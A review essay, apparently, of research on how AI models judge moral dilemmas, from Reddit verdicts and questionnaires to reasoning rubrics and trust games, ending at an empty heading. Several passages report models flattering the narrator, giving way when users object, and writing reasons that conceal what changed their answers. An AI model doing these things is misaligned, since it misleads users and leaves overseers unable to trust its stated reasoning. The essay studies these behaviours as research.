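In one post, a woman refused to go into a shop to buy emergency contraception for her 18-year-old sister, who has social anxiety, and told her to get it herself. The top comment blamed the poster because the sister risked a pregnancy. The seven models' answers covered all four possible allocations of blame. Most of them treated the case as a question of how far to accommodate an anxious sibling and ignored the fact that the purchase was emergency contraception. Claude Haiku's answer praised the poster for helping her sister grow.

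Pooling the seven models' verdicts worked better. Sachdeva and van Nuenen counted how many models gave each verdict and compared the count with the share of commenters who gave it. On average, the more models blamed the poster, the more commenters did too, and the same held for blaming the other party. This comparison does not show how often the pooled verdict would match the majority on a particular post.

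Newer models agree with one another more often. *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* (van Nuenen and Sachdeva, 2026) tested four models released in 2024 and 2025 (GPT-4.1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek V3 and Qwen2.5-72B) on 2,939 posts from early 2025. Pairs of models gave the same verdict 63% to 77% of the time. All four are larger than the small open models that disagreed most in the earlier study, so the increase may come from the choice of models as much as from progress.

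### When commenters are divided

The official verdict doesn't show how many people disagreed with it, so *The Pluralistic Moral Gap* (Russo, Nozza and colleagues, 2026) kept every commenter's judgement, reduced to acceptable or unacceptable. The study started with 22,451 posts from the second half of 2024, used GPT-4o-mini to rewrite each one without the forum's vocabulary, and discarded any that the same model still identified as coming from the forum. This left 1,618 dilemmas with an average of 32 human judgements each.

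The researchers asked ten models from 2024 and early 2025 to judge each dilemma as many times as people had, and measured distributional agreement by the gap between the shares of human and model judgements that were "acceptable". OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini, o1 and o3-mini had average gaps of 0.23 to 0.25, and the others, including three Claude models, had average gaps of 0.29 to 0.34. A "council" that drew its answers from all the models did slightly better, at 0.22. Telling models to answer as Reddit users of particular ages and genders did not improve agreement.

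All the models' judgements were close to people's when more than 90% of commenters agreed. On the dilemmas that split commenters most evenly, the gap rose to about 0.30 for the council and 0.34 for the OpenAI models. Russo and colleagues conclude that models reproduce human judgements only where people largely agree.

Part of this decline is arithmetic. A program that always gave the majority's verdict would have a gap of about 0.05 where 95% of people agree and 0.45 where 55% do. Russo and colleagues selected nearly equal numbers of dilemmas at each level of consensus, so the program's average gap would be about 0.25, no worse than GPT-4o-mini's. A program that split its answers evenly on every dilemma would also average about 0.25, so the average alone is not enough to distinguish them, but its gaps would be smallest on the most divided dilemmas. The models' gaps grew with disagreement,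 as the majority program's would, so their fault was being too decisive on divided questions, which is different from misunderstanding the dilemmas.

The models also sided with the minority on some dilemmas. At temperature 0, a model gives practically one answer per dilemma, so the smallest average gap it could achieve is about 0.25, by always siding with the majority. The ten models' gaps ranged from 0.29 to 0.41.

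Russo and colleagues also compared the reasons people and models gave. They used a classifier to extract values, such as honesty or family, from each explanation and grouped them into 60 categories. Nine of the ten most common values were the same for people and models, but the top ten made up 82% of the models' mentions and only 35% of people's. Autonomy accounted for 22% of the models' mentions, compared with 5.5% of people's.

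Some of this contrast probably arises because the ten models have similar writing styles, while the thousands of commenters have very different ones. The gap between people and models was smaller within single dilemmas. On a scale from 0 (every explanation cites the same value) to 1 (all values are equally common), people averaged 0.57 and models 0.46.

To widen the range of values the models used, Russo and colleagues counted how often people mentioned each value on a given topic. For each run, they used those counts to draw a random set of weighted values and told the model to judge by them. The average gap fell from 22 percentage points to 8, and on 300 new dilemmas it fell from 24 to 11. The method did more than make answers more random, since random answers would have increased the gap where people agreed. But the reported gap of 5 points on the most divided dilemmas is suspiciously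 small, because two samples of 32 people from the same evenly divided population would differ by about 10 points on average. The wider range of values is less impressive than the smaller gap, because the prompt told the models which values to use.

### Siding with the person who tells the story

A poster usually tells the story from their own side, and a model may simply agree with whoever is speaking. Russo and colleagues found signs of this in the original posts. On a measure where 0 means identical distributions, the models' answers diverged from the commenters' by 0.12 when more than 90% of commenters supported the poster, and by more than 0.35 when more than 90% condemned the poster. After the posts were rewritten, these figures were 0.12 and 0.14, so the models had probably been responding to how the poster told the story rather than to the facts. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva cite a study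 by Cheng and colleagues in which models affirmed conflicting moral perspectives in nearly half of such cases when the framing changed. In *ELEPHANT* (2025), the reasoning models DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini did no better than other models on the forum's posts.

Van Nuenen and Sachdeva tested how wording affects verdicts by having another model rewrite the posts. Removing a sentence or changing a trivial detail altered 7.5% of verdicts, about as many as repeating the original prompt did. Rewriting the post in the third person altered 27%. They take this as evidence that models treat narrative perspective as morally relevant.

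However, perspective is probably not the main cause, because most of the effect appeared without a change of narrator. Another version kept the first person but dropped the forum's language and ended with "Am I at fault?", and it still changed 21% of verdicts. The change in style may matter more, perhaps because models have learned how Redditors judge posts written in that style. If so, comparisons that use the original posts measure how well a model imitates the forum, which may differ from how it would judge the same conflict elsewhere.

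People asking for advice don't usually supply a list of verdicts. When van Nuenen and Sachdeva gave the models only the dilemma, with no instructions, and had another model classify the replies, the share that blamed only the narrator fell from 38% to 9%. The models gave no verdict in 21% of replies to the unaltered posts. The classification was imperfect, since two human readers agreed on the exact category only 66% of the time, but they agreed on whether the narrator was to blame 89% of the time. So a model may agree well with Reddit in a test but rarely tell a user they were in the wrong.

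### Moral questionnaires and what their scores mean

Questionnaires avoid the narrator's influence by asking about values directly. The Moral Foundations Questionnaire has 30 items covering the foundations of care, fairness, loyalty, authority and sanctity. *Moral Foundations of Large Language Models* (2023) explains that respondents rate their agreement with statements in some items and, in others, rate how relevant a consideration is to their moral decisions, such as whether someone conformed to the traditions of society. The researcher converts the answers into a score from 0 to 5 for each foundation.

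In the Moral Foundations Vignettes, respondents instead rate how serious specific violations are, according to *Differences in the Moral Foundations of Large Language Models* (Kirgis, 2025). In principle, responses to the two instruments should be consistent, so someone who says that loyalty matters greatly should judge a betrayal more harshly than someone who says it hardly matters.

In 2024, Nunes and colleagues tested the language models of the time and found that the principles the models endorsed in the abstract were a poor guide to their judgements of concrete cases. *Large Language Model Psychometrics* (2025), a review of psychological tests for models, describes this gap as systematic. Yu and colleagues call it "moral hypocrisy".

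That term suggests that the model professes a principle it does not hold, but there are more ordinary explanations. Questionnaires resemble opinion surveys and vignettes resemble stories about bad behaviour, so a model may have learned how people respond to each without learning to make the responses consistent. Even a respondent with coherent views can give answers to the two that seem to conflict. Someone might think that authority has no moral importance, yet condemn a pupil who insults a teacher because the insult is cruel.

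In a human survey, researchers can check whether people with higher loyalty scores also judge betrayal more harshly. Repeated runs of one model contain no such differences between individuals. Yu and colleagues cite work by Abdurahman and colleagues that found limited variance in models' answers. If a model gives loyalty a 3 in nearly every run, researchers cannot use that score to predict its vignette ratings, even if its values are consistent. A better experiment would give the model an instruction that raises its loyalty score and then check whether it also judges betrayal more harshly.

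In *AI Psychometrics*, Pellert, Lechner and colleagues (2024) defend giving psychological questionnaires to models. They argue that models pick up traits from the people whose text they learn from, and that these traits could influence what the models do. They use "traits" metaphorically and do not claim that a model has a human personality. But even for a metaphorical trait, the score has to predict something besides answers to the same questionnaire. The work of Nunes and colleagues is evidence that scores often did not.

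The score may also depend heavily on the prompt. *Large Language Model Psychometrics* describes research by Simmons in which models adapted their moral justifications to a political identity mentioned in the prompt. A questionnaire score therefore describes a model's answers under one set of instructions. To treat it as a measure of the model's values, researchers would need to find similar scores under other instructions and show that the scores predict, to some extent, the model's judgements of particular cases.

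The questionnaire has problems with human respondents as well. Zakharin and Bates (2021), in *Remapping the foundations of morality*, analysed answers from 11,496 people and found that the theory's five factors fitted them poorly. A seven-factor model fitted better. It separated loyalty to one's clan from loyalty to one's country, for example, and included a general tendency to agree with items. People with that tendency will score high on the agreement items whatever they value, and an AI model that leans towards "no", as several did in the yes–no experiments, could score low for reasons equally unrelated to values.

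The evidence for the five factors is weaker still outside the West. *Understanding and assessing personality across cultures*, a review of psychological tests, notes that the original study relied on large, mainly US samples and that the five-factor model failed in a study of 27 countries. The MFQ-2, a 2023 revision, splits fairness into equality and proportionality (rewarding people according to merit). According to *The immorality of too much money*, it has 36 items, which people rate from "does not describe me at all" to "describes me extremely well". The MFQ-2 works better across countries, but it is even less clear what "me" refers to when a language model answers.

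### Whose answers form the human baseline

Psychologists use the acronym WEIRD for societies that are Western, educated, industrialised, rich and democratic. When most of a study's participants come from these societies, its "human" answer mostly reflects WEIRD views. In a hypothetical survey, 90% of respondents come from Western countries, where 30% of people approve of some act, and the rest come from countries where 60% approve. The survey average is 33%. If only one person in seven worldwide lived in the Western countries, the global figure would be about 56%. A model that answered 33% would match the survey exactly but would be about 23 points below the global figure.

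Models are also likely to share the bias of such a sample, because their training text overrepresents many of the same people. A close match may mean only that the model's training text and the survey left out the same populations. Russo and colleagues acknowledge that their commenters probably reflect Anglo-American norms and may not represent people who are less comfortable discussing their lives online. Weighting countries by population would correct the hypothetical average above, but not a survey that reached only wealthy, English-speaking internet users in each country.

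Researchers can look for cultural differences in models by asking the same question in different languages. Jin and colleagues (2024), cited in MINT, extended Moral Machine-style trolley tests to 107 languages. Such a test can show whether a model's preferences vary by language, but linking those preferences to cultures is difficult. Spanish and Arabic are each spoken in many countries, and the original Moral Machine survey ran in only ten languages, so it has no human answers for comparison in most of the 107.

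Different answers in two languages could also reflect poor translation or weak comprehension. Researchers can check for this by balancing the options and including easy cases, as Oh and Demberg did, but they would have to do so in every language.

### Holding a culture's views and describing them

Asking a model how much purity matters is a different test from asking it how much purity matters to the average Moroccan. The table shows invented ratings on a scale from 1 to 5, including survey averages of 2.5 in the United States and 4.1 in Morocco.

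| | Its own rating | Its estimate for the US | Its estimate for Morocco |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model P | 2.5 | 2.5 | 4.1 |
| Model Q | 3.3 | 2.5 | 3.0 |

Model P gives the average American answer but accurately describes the views of both Americans and Moroccans. Model Q's own answer falls between the American and Moroccan averages, but it seriously misdescribes Moroccans' views. P is therefore the better choice for simulating survey respondents. Someone in Morocco who asked P for moral advice might still get an American answer, and giving P better information about Morocco would not necessarily change that.

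UMass Amherst's *Mohammad Atari Discusses Research on the Morality of AI* describes earlier work by Atari and colleagues in which the views models expressed tended to repeat the values of WEIRD societies. In *Do AI Systems Accurately Estimate Moral Diversity Around the Globe?*, Zewail, Figueroa and colleagues (2026) tested how well models describe other people's views. They asked models to estimate moral values in 48 countries and compared the estimates with survey answers from 90,802 people.

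The models included GPT-3.5, GPT-4, GPT-4o (released in 2024) and versions of Llama and Gemini. According to Dolan (2026), in *Scientists tested AI's moral compass*, the researchers asked the models how the average person in each country would answer each MFQ-2 question about the six foundations, and repeated every question ten times. They adjusted the human data for each country's age and sex distribution. For each country, they calculated the Euclidean distance between the six estimated scores and the six real ones.

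The distances were largest for countries in the Middle East and sub-Saharan Africa. *Moral Stereotyping in Large Language Models* reports that the GPT models tended to overestimate overall moral concern in some Western countries, including the United States, Canada and Australia, and to underestimate it in Nigeria, Morocco and Indonesia. Across countries, the models tended to overestimate care and underestimate purity.

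Asking in English did not cause these errors. Zewail and colleagues surveyed another 4,666 people in nine countries where English is not the main language, and questioned the models in local languages such as Arabic and Urdu. The models still underestimated moral values in the non-Western populations. The errors also did not depend on one theory of morality, because a similar pattern appeared with a different framework and data from 63 countries. However, the original participants answered online, so they may have been more educated or more connected to the rest of the world than other people in their countries.

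Zewail and colleagues interpret the pattern as stereotyping, but it may have a simpler explanation. *Do Large Language Models Understand Morality Across Cultures?* (2025) found that models tend to compress the moral differences between countries. Suppose people average 3.2 in one country and 4.0 in another, while a model estimates 3.5 and 3.7. The model ranks the countries correctly but overestimates the first and underestimates the second. If the non-Western participants gave higher ratings on average, compression alone could produce the reported pattern.

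The ranking of the countries would help separate the two explanations. If the model compresses its estimates, they should rise and fall with the survey scores but vary less. If it is biased towards rating non-Western people as caring less about morality, it would tend to put those countries below Western ones even where the survey put them above. People in some countries may also choose higher numbers on rating scales whatever the question, and a model that did not account for this would seem to underestimate their moral concern. Subtracting each country's average across the six foundations would remove much of that effect and show whether the model could identify which values mattered most there.

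## Testing the reasons behind a verdict

To find out why a model gives a verdict or questionnaire rating, researchers mostly study the reasons it writes. They grade how sophisticated its arguments are, sort them by ethical theory, check them against experts' lists, or ask people to compare them with human answers without telling them which are which. All of these methods rely on a connection between the written reasons and the verdict, which is uncertain for both models and people.

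### Grading arguments by stage

The psychologist Lawrence Kohlberg asked people about moral dilemmas, such as whether Heinz should steal a drug he cannot afford if his wife will die without it. Kohlberg was more interested in their reasons than in their verdicts, and he sorted the reasons into six stages. At stages 1 and 2, people cite punishment and self-interest. At stages 3 and 4, they cite other people's expectations and the need for rules. At stages 5 and 6, which Kohlberg called post-conventional, they appeal to abstract principles, such as a right to life that outweighs property.

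The Defining Issues Test turns this into a questionnaire. Respondents read a dilemma and a list of 12 considerations, then rank the four most important, which earn 4, 3, 2 and 1 points. The "P-score" is the percentage of points that go to post-conventional considerations, so someone who ranks such items first and third scores 60% on that dilemma. The list also includes grand-sounding but meaningless statements to help catch respondents who choose by tone. MINT describes a 2024 study by Khandelwal and colleagues in which GPT-4, when tested in English, Spanish, Russian and Chinese, had P-scores comparable to those of graduate students. In Hindi, the version of ChatGPT they tested did no better than chance. The test is decades old and only requires respondents to recognise good reasons, so a high score is weak evidence that a model would produce such reasons itself.

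In *Reasoning or Rhetoric?*, Kasat, Singh and colleagues (2026) had models argue in their own words instead. They gave six classic dilemmas, including Heinz's and the trolley problem, to 13 models released in 2024 and 2025, such as Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-4o, DeepSeek R1 and Llama 4 Scout. Another language model then assigned a stage to each of more than 600 replies.

| Stage | Models' replies | Typical human figure |
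|---|---|---|
| 1 to 3 | 4% | 30% |
| 4 | 10% | 50% |
| 5 | 55% | 15% |
| 6 | 31% | 5% |

The average stage hardly changed. It ranged from 5.28 to 5.61 across the dilemmas and from 5.20 to 5.61 across three styles of prompt, and even Ministral 8B, the smallest model, averaged 5.17. People's reasoning varies more from topic to topic. Kasat and colleagues also report that some models, especially GPT-OSS-120B, Llama 4 Scout and Qwen3-80B, gave high-stage arguments for choices that fitted a lower stage. They call the overall pattern "moral ventriloquism", and suspect that post-training has taught models to sound like mature moral reasoners without the development that normally produces such language.

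The comparison with people is the weakest part of the study. Kasat and colleagues did not have the same judge grade human answers. They cite the Moral Machine survey as a source for their human baseline, but it recorded people's choices about whom a self-driving car should spare, not their reasons. A judge that rewards any mention of rights or dignity might place many adults' written answers at stage 5 too.

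The uniformity can also be read another way, because the replies were alike only in stage. Kasat and colleagues argue that a system which gives identical outputs to different problems is not reasoning about them, but one reply could defend a patient's right to the truth and another the equal worth of everyone in a lifeboat, and both would be post-conventional. A moral philosopher might well score 5 or 6 on every dilemma. Finding a mismatch between arguments and choices assumes that choices have stages too, which is doubtful because people at the same Kohlberg stage can reach opposite verdicts about Heinz.

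Kasat and colleagues acknowledge that they have not shown that post-training is the cause. They also accept that their argument may be circular, because the highest stages resemble what post-training rewards and the judges had the same kind of training. They offer Qwen3-30B Coder, a model tuned for programming, as a partial control, and say that it had lower stage scores than its general-purpose counterparts. But it averaged 5.33, higher than the 5.00 of Qwen3-32B, a general-purpose model of about the same size. The base versions of the same models would be a better control. The study does show that current assistants write in a post-conventional style almost regardless of the dilemma, so a high stage score is little evidence of how a particular model judges.

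### Sorting arguments by ethical theory

In *Are Language Models Consequentialist or Deontological Moral Reasoners?*, Samway, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2025) classified arguments rather than ranking them. They wrote 640 dilemmas in the style of the Moral Machine, with groups of one to five people who differed in age, gender, fitness or social status. After reading about 100 model replies, they listed 16 common rationales. Eight were consequentialist, meaning they were based on the choice's outcomes, such as the number of lives saved or a person's future contribution. The researchers classed the other eight, such as treating everyone equally or obeying the law, as deontological. Gemini 2.5 Flash then labelled the replies, and its labels agreed fairly well with human labels on a sample (an F1 score of 0.82, where 1 is perfect).

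They varied whether a model reasoned before choosing or chose first and explained afterwards. The table gives averages across all the models.

| | Reasons, then chooses | Chooses, then explains |
|---|---|---|
| Share of consequentialist rationales minus share of deontological ones | 0.05 | 0.23 |
| Score for saving the larger group (1 = always) | 0.79 | 0.64 |

A difference of 0.05 means about 53% of the rationales were consequentialist, and a difference of 0.23 means about 62%. Reasoning before the choice was very slightly consequentialist on average, although Samway and colleagues describe it as mainly deontological. It leaned towards deontology when the groups differed in gender or social status, and strongly towards consequentialism when they differed in age.

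Models that chose first therefore gave more outcome-based reasons but saved fewer people. Samway and colleagues suggest that these models choose by associations learned in training and then construct a consequentialist justification. This is plausible, but the choices may also explain some of the difference in reasons. A model that has saved one doctor instead of five strangers can't justify that choice by counting lives. An obvious alternative is the doctor's future contribution, which also counts as a consequentialist reason. Comparing explanations only where the model made the same choice in both orders would separate the two effects.

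Models that often cited the number of lives also tended to save the larger group, and this relationship was generally stronger when they gave their reasoning before choosing. Several other rationales showed the same pattern. Samway and colleagues take this as a sign that reasoning given before a choice more faithfully reflects how the model decides, though they note that they can't establish causation. The correlations also compare one model with another, so they don't show that a particular argument led to a particular choice.

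More capable models relied more on consequentialist rationales when the groups were unequal in size, and more on deontological ones when they were equal. MINT calls this "context-sensitive rationalisation", which seems uncharitable. When each group contains one person, "save more lives" does not favour either, so someone who cares about both outcomes and fairness would decide based on fairness.

The study also adds to the evidence on whether reasoning makes models more utilitarian. Samway and colleagues paired six reasoning models with similar models that had no special training in reasoning. Five of the six used more consequentialist rationales than the models they were paired with, and all six were more likely to save the larger group. The score for saving the larger group was 0.58 for Llama 3.1 8B and 0.87 for a version of it trained on DeepSeek R1's output.

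### Checking arguments against experts' lists

Neither a stage nor a theoretical label indicates whether an argument is any good. Chiu, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *MoReBench*, tried to measure quality by recruiting 53 people with training or professional experience in moral philosophy. For each of 1,000 dilemmas, an expert wrote a rubric of at least 20 criteria that a good analysis should meet or avoid, and another expert reviewed it. The criteria carry weights from −3 (critically detrimental) to +3 (critically important). An answer satisfies a positive criterion by including the point and a negative one by leaving it out. If $w_j$ is the weight of criterion $j$, the score is in effect

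$$\frac{\sum_{j\ \text{satisfied}} |w_j|}{\sum_j |w_j|}$$

Suppose a rubric has weights of +3, +2, +1 and −3. An answer that makes the first and third points and avoids the harmful one scores $(3+1+3)/9$, or 78%. An empty answer scores 33%, because it too avoids the harmful point.

Chiu and colleagues applied half of the rubrics to the reasoning text that 14 models, including GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek R1, produced before their final answers. Another model graded the text. On average, the models satisfied 81% of the criteria about avoiding harmful advice but only 48% of those about logically connecting and weighing considerations. The paper's text gives these averages as 77.5% and 41.5%, which do not match its figures for the individual models. Scores were almost unrelated to performance on well-known tests of mathematics, coding and general knowledge.

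Some of the scores are probably low because the graded text was only a summary of the model's reasoning, which leaves points out. Developers of closed models usually release only such summaries. Gemini 2.5 Pro met 27% of the criteria on logical reasoning, the lowest figure of all, but it came first when Zhu and Lazar graded the open-ended answers of 13 models against the same rubrics.

The experts' own essays also scored well below the maximum of 1. To check the rubrics, Chiu and colleagues asked experts to write strong answers of about 500 words to 30 of the dilemmas. One set averaged 0.53, and another that argued for the opposite conclusions averaged 0.55. The similarity suggests that the rubrics do not favour one conclusion. The scores also suggest that even a good short essay omits much of what an expert would list, so a low score is not in itself a sign of poor reasoning.

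This is close to Zhu and Lazar's main objection. The philosophers wrote lists but the models wrote essays, and the frontier models' coverage rose from 68–72% to 84–89% when they wrote lists too. The two sets of figures measure slightly different things, because a list earned credit for mentioning a feature the philosophers had warned against, whereas an essay earned credit for not having that feature.

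Zhu and Lazar also counted what each side had left out. Across 11 models and 100 dilemmas, 5,748 points appeared only in a model's list and 2,542 only in the philosophers'. List length explains part of the gap, since GPT-5.4 wrote about 36 criteria per dilemma and the philosophers about 23. But Gemini 2.5 Pro, whose lists were as short as the philosophers', still made 1.6 times as many unique points as it missed.

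Many of the models' extra points could apply to almost any dilemma. About 45% concerned framing and practical wisdom, such as presenting both sides fairly or connecting the reasons to the conclusion. The philosophers' unique points were more often about the consequences of the particular case. In one dilemma, a journalist must decide whether to write a tribute to a band whose singer faces credible allegations of misconduct. GPT-5.4's list included consulting an editor and admitting that the facts were incomplete. Only the philosophers noted that another journalist might write the tribute anyway, and that the rest of the band might be blameless.

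Finally, Zhu and Lazar argue that many of the philosophers' criteria are too narrow. One required an answer to explain that refusing medication "leaves your therapist with an unclear path forward", which many good answers would omit. They used GPT-5.4 to find and rewrite such criteria, with Gemini 3.1 Pro as reviewer. This changed 44% of the criteria, and the average score rose from 71% to 89%.

The new rubrics are fairer to models that take a different position, but they also make it easier to score well. Gemma 3 4B, a small model, now scores 89%, almost the same as Claude Opus 4.6 at 90%. Small models also did well at writing lists, so both tasks may mostly measure whether a model can name the relevant topics, such as a conflict between honesty and loyalty, which is much easier than resolving the conflict.

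Zhu and Lazar's reply is convincing on the narrower point that a low MoReBench score does not show a model is unaware of the considerations it left out, since the model will often list them when asked. The reply does not show that the model weighs those considerations well, or would notice them without being asked. They accept that rubrics do not test whether a recommendation follows from the arguments, and that models may do worse in less tidy situations.

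### Blind comparison with human answers

In a moral Turing test, people read moral arguments without knowing whether a person or a machine wrote them, then rate the arguments, guess their source, or both. In *Attributions Toward Artificial Agents in a Modified Moral Turing Test* (2024), Aharoni and colleagues showed 299 American adults explanations of why various acts were wrong, some written by people and some by GPT-4. The participants rated GPT-4's explanations higher on almost every measure, including trustworthiness. They also identified the source correctly significantly more often than chance, so GPT-4 failed the test. Aharoni and colleagues suggest this may be because its explanations seemed too good.

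Dillion and colleagues (2025) used a harder standard in *AI Language Model Rivals Expert Ethicist in Perceived Moral Expertise*, comparing advice from GPT-4o with advice from "The Ethicist", a New York Times column. American readers rated GPT-4o's advice as slightly more moral, trustworthy and thoughtful than the column's.

A 2024 study by Garcia, Qian and Palminteri found a similar preference for models' judgements, and Kasat and colleagues note that its participants were only modestly better than chance at identifying them. They were also less likely to agree with a judgement if they believed that a machine had written it. The preference and the penalty are compatible, as these invented agreement rates show:

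| | Reader thinks a person wrote it | Reader thinks a machine wrote it |
|---|---|---|
| Written by a model | 80% | 65% |
| Written by a person | 70% | 55% |

Readers agree with the model's text more often in both columns, but agreement is 15 points lower when they believe a machine wrote the text. Prejudice may not explain the whole gap, because readers formed these beliefs themselves. Some may have disliked an argument first and then concluded that a machine wrote it. Assigning the labels "human" and "AI" at random would show how much the belief itself matters.

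These ratings show that readers like a model's arguments, perhaps partly because the tone is fluent and balanced. The ratings are poor evidence of how the model produced those arguments. They also come from dilemmas in which somebody has already picked out the relevant facts.

In *Discerning What Matters*, Kilov, Hendy and colleagues (2025) tried to deal with both problems. They asked six models and a group of people to pick out the morally relevant features of a case, weight them, explain why each one matters, reach a judgement, and say what further information they would want. Other people then compared pairs of answers on each task.

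The first experiment used 12 vignettes from published datasets. From 2,016 planned comparisons or more, Kilov and colleagues estimated a strength $\beta$ for each model, with the human answers set to 0. The estimated probability that a model's answer beats the human one is

$$\frac{1}{1 + e^{-\beta}}$$

GPT-4o's $\beta$ for identifying relevant features was 0.33, so its answer would win about 58% of the time. Its answers were significantly better than the human answers on four of the five tasks, and no model was significantly worse on any task. The human answers were better than average, because the researchers had chosen the best of four to six for each vignette.

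Published vignettes leave out nearly everything irrelevant, which makes the morally relevant features easier to identify. For the second experiment, Kilov and colleagues wrote 12 new scenarios that buried the relevant facts among irrelevant ones and avoided morally loaded words. Several models were now significantly worse than people at identifying the relevant features. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's $\beta$ was 0.14 in the first experiment and, according to MINT, −0.35 in the second. This means its answers won about 53% of comparisons with people in the first experiment and about 41% in the second.

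This is the best evidence in the section that tidy vignettes make models look better than they are, but irrelevant detail may not have been the only cause of the lower scores in the second experiment. Its scenarios were also new, whereas those in the first were already in print and the models may have seen them in training. Researchers could separate the two effects by testing each new scenario with and without the irrelevant details. All six models date from 2024 and early 2025, so newer ones may do better.

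The result also limits what we can conclude from Zhu and Lazar's findings. A model may list almost everything that philosophers consider relevant to a prepared dilemma, but fail to notice the same facts in a long email about something else. An assistant that handles someone's correspondence needs to be able to notice such facts at least as much as it needs to be able to list them for a prepared dilemma.

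### Whether written reasons produced the verdict

A model generates text in order, so an explanation written after a verdict cannot have caused the verdict, though it could still describe the cause correctly. Reasoning written before the verdict can influence it, because the model takes that text into account, but the real cause may be something the reasoning leaves out.

In one test in *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023), Turpin and colleagues gave models worked examples in which the correct answer was always "(A)". The models then chose "(A)" more often on new questions, but justified their choices with arguments about the content. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Chen and colleagues slipped hints into questions. When a hint changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it about 25% of the time and DeepSeek R1 39%. A moral argument could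 easily conceal a similar influence, such as the order of the options or several models' tendency to answer "no" in the yes–no experiments.

Chiu and colleagues defend studying reasoning text by citing evidence that it can be informative on difficult tasks, where a model has to use it as working memory. This defence is stronger for a complicated kidney allocation than for the switch case. A model can answer the switch case in a single word, so it may have reached a verdict before it writes any reasoning.

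Researchers can test whether the stated reasoning affects the verdict by editing it. They might delete the sentence about the number of lives, or replace it with an argument for the other side, and let the model continue. If the verdict rarely changes, the original reasoning probably had little effect on it. Researchers can also check whether the model's verdict in another case fits its stated reason. For example, a model might refuse to push the man off the footbridge on the grounds that it is wrong to use someone as a means. The lever version of the case also uses him as a means, so if the model pulls the lever, either the stated reason did not produce its earlier refusal or other considerations outweighed that reason.

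Nunes and colleagues ran a test of this second kind on models from 2023, comparing their answers to questionnaires with their judgements of vignettes. According to MINT, endorsements of abstract principles accounted for 1 to 10% of the variation in GPT-4's and Claude 2.1's judgements of concrete cases, compared with 17 to 38% in people, which is not high either. The models' figures may be low partly because their answers varied little between runs.

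People's explanations of their own verdicts are often unreliable too, as Hauser and colleagues found with the switch and footbridge cases. In 2000, Haidt, Björklund and Murphy described a more extreme version called moral dumbfounding. They told students about a brother and sister who have sex once, use two forms of contraception, keep it secret and feel closer afterwards. Many students condemned the act and cited the risk of deformed children or emotional damage. When the interviewer pointed out that the story excluded these harms, they often admitted they could not give a reason but still said the act was wrong. Haidt concluded that people usually reach moral verdicts by intuition and look for reasons afterwards.

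Royzman, Kim and Leeman challenged this conclusion in *The Curious Tale of Julie and Mark* (2015). They found that many participants did not believe the act was harmless, even though the story described it that way. Someone who thinks incest is likely to damage a family has a reason for condemning it, even if an interviewer rejects that reason. On this view, very few people are truly dumbfounded.

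A language model can nearly always generate another reason for its verdict, so it will rarely respond that it has none. This makes a lack of reasons harder to detect in models than in people. An interviewer could rule out a model's reasons one at a time, as Haidt and colleagues did with students, and see whether the verdict stays the same. But assistants tend to change their answers when a user disagrees, so the verdict might change because the interviewer objected and not because the model had run out of reasons. To check for this, the interviewer could sometimes object to a reason that plays no part in the model's argument. If the verdict changes just as often after these objections, the model is responding to the disagreement itself.

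## Trust games

Economic games ask players for an amount of money instead of an argument, so a fluent explanation cannot stand in for a choice. In the trust game, which Joyce Berg, John Dickhaut and Kevin McCabe introduced in 1995, a sender with 10 dollars decides how much of it, $x$, to give to a receiver. The experimenter triples the gift, and the receiver decides how much, $y$, to return. The payoffs are

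$$\text{sender: } 10 - x + y \qquad\qquad \text{receiver: } 3x - y$$

If the sender gives 5 dollars, the receiver gets 15. If the receiver then returns 6, the sender finishes with 11 dollars and the receiver with 9, so both gain. In the original design the receiver also started with 10 dollars, which these formulas leave out.

Two purely selfish players would never exchange anything. A selfish receiver keeps all the money, so a sender who foresees this expects to finish with $10 - x$ and does best by sending nothing. Playing ten rounds doesn't change this if both players know which round is the last. The receiver will keep everything in round ten whatever happened before, so neither player has a reason to build trust in round nine, and the same argument applies to every earlier round.

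People play differently. According to Affonso (2026), *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation*, human senders give about half of their money on average, and receivers return 37% of the tripled amount. A sender who gives $x$ dollars and gets back a share $r$ of the tripled amount finishes with $10 + x(3r - 1)$ dollars, so the sender profits only if $r$ is above one third. At 37%, giving 5 dollars earns the sender a profit of 55 cents.

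### Generosity, risk and betrayal

Researchers usually measure trust by the amount sent, but a sender may have other motives. Some senders may want the receiver to have the money, and others may want the two players' total to be as large as possible, which favours sending because the amount sent is tripled. *The determinants of trust*, a study of large samples in six OECD countries, found that the returns people expected explained only a small part of the variation in what they sent.

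The dictator game isolates these motives. The experimenter still triples the gift, but the receiver cannot return anything. *The role of future planning, patience, and risk tolerance for prospective reciprocity* treats the difference between a person's gifts in the two games as the part that depends on expecting or hoping for a return. *Can Large Language Model Agents Simulate Human Trust Behavior?* (Xie, Chen and colleagues, 2024) cites a human experiment in which senders gave an average of $6.0 in the trust game and $3.6 in the dictator game. On those figures, senders would have given about 60% of the trust game amount even if the receiver could return nothing.

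A sender may also send money because they like to gamble. Researchers can check this by replacing the receiver with a computer that returns money at the same odds as human receivers did, as in *Brain substrates explain differences in the adoption and degree of financial digitalization*. *Trust Games and Beyond* describes a study by Houser and colleagues in which attitudes to risk explained people's choices when the odds were known and no person was involved, but had no systematic relation to their choices in the trust game.

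Finally, someone may accept the odds but hate the thought of another person cheating them. To measure this, researchers ask for a minimum acceptable probability. In the version that Xie and colleagues used, both players get 10 dollars if the sender declines to trust. If the sender trusts and the receiver honours it, each gets 15, and if the receiver does not, the sender gets 8 and the receiver 22. The sender states the lowest probability $p$ of an honest receiver at which they would take the chance. Someone who cared only about their own average winnings would need

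$$15p + 8(1-p) \geq 10$$

which means a $p$ of at least 2/7, or about 29%. A person who asks for more may dislike risk, the unequal outcome or betrayal. The risky dictator game keeps the same payoffs but leaves the outcome to chance, so the difference between a person's answers in the two games measures their aversion to betrayal.

In *The Betrayal Aversion Elicitation Task*, participants required an average probability of 53.5% before trusting a person and 49.4% before trusting chance. The average gap was small, but individuals differed widely. About 45% of participants demanded better odds from a person, by an average of 24 percentage points, while 32% demanded better odds from chance, by about 21 points.

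### Early comparisons with people

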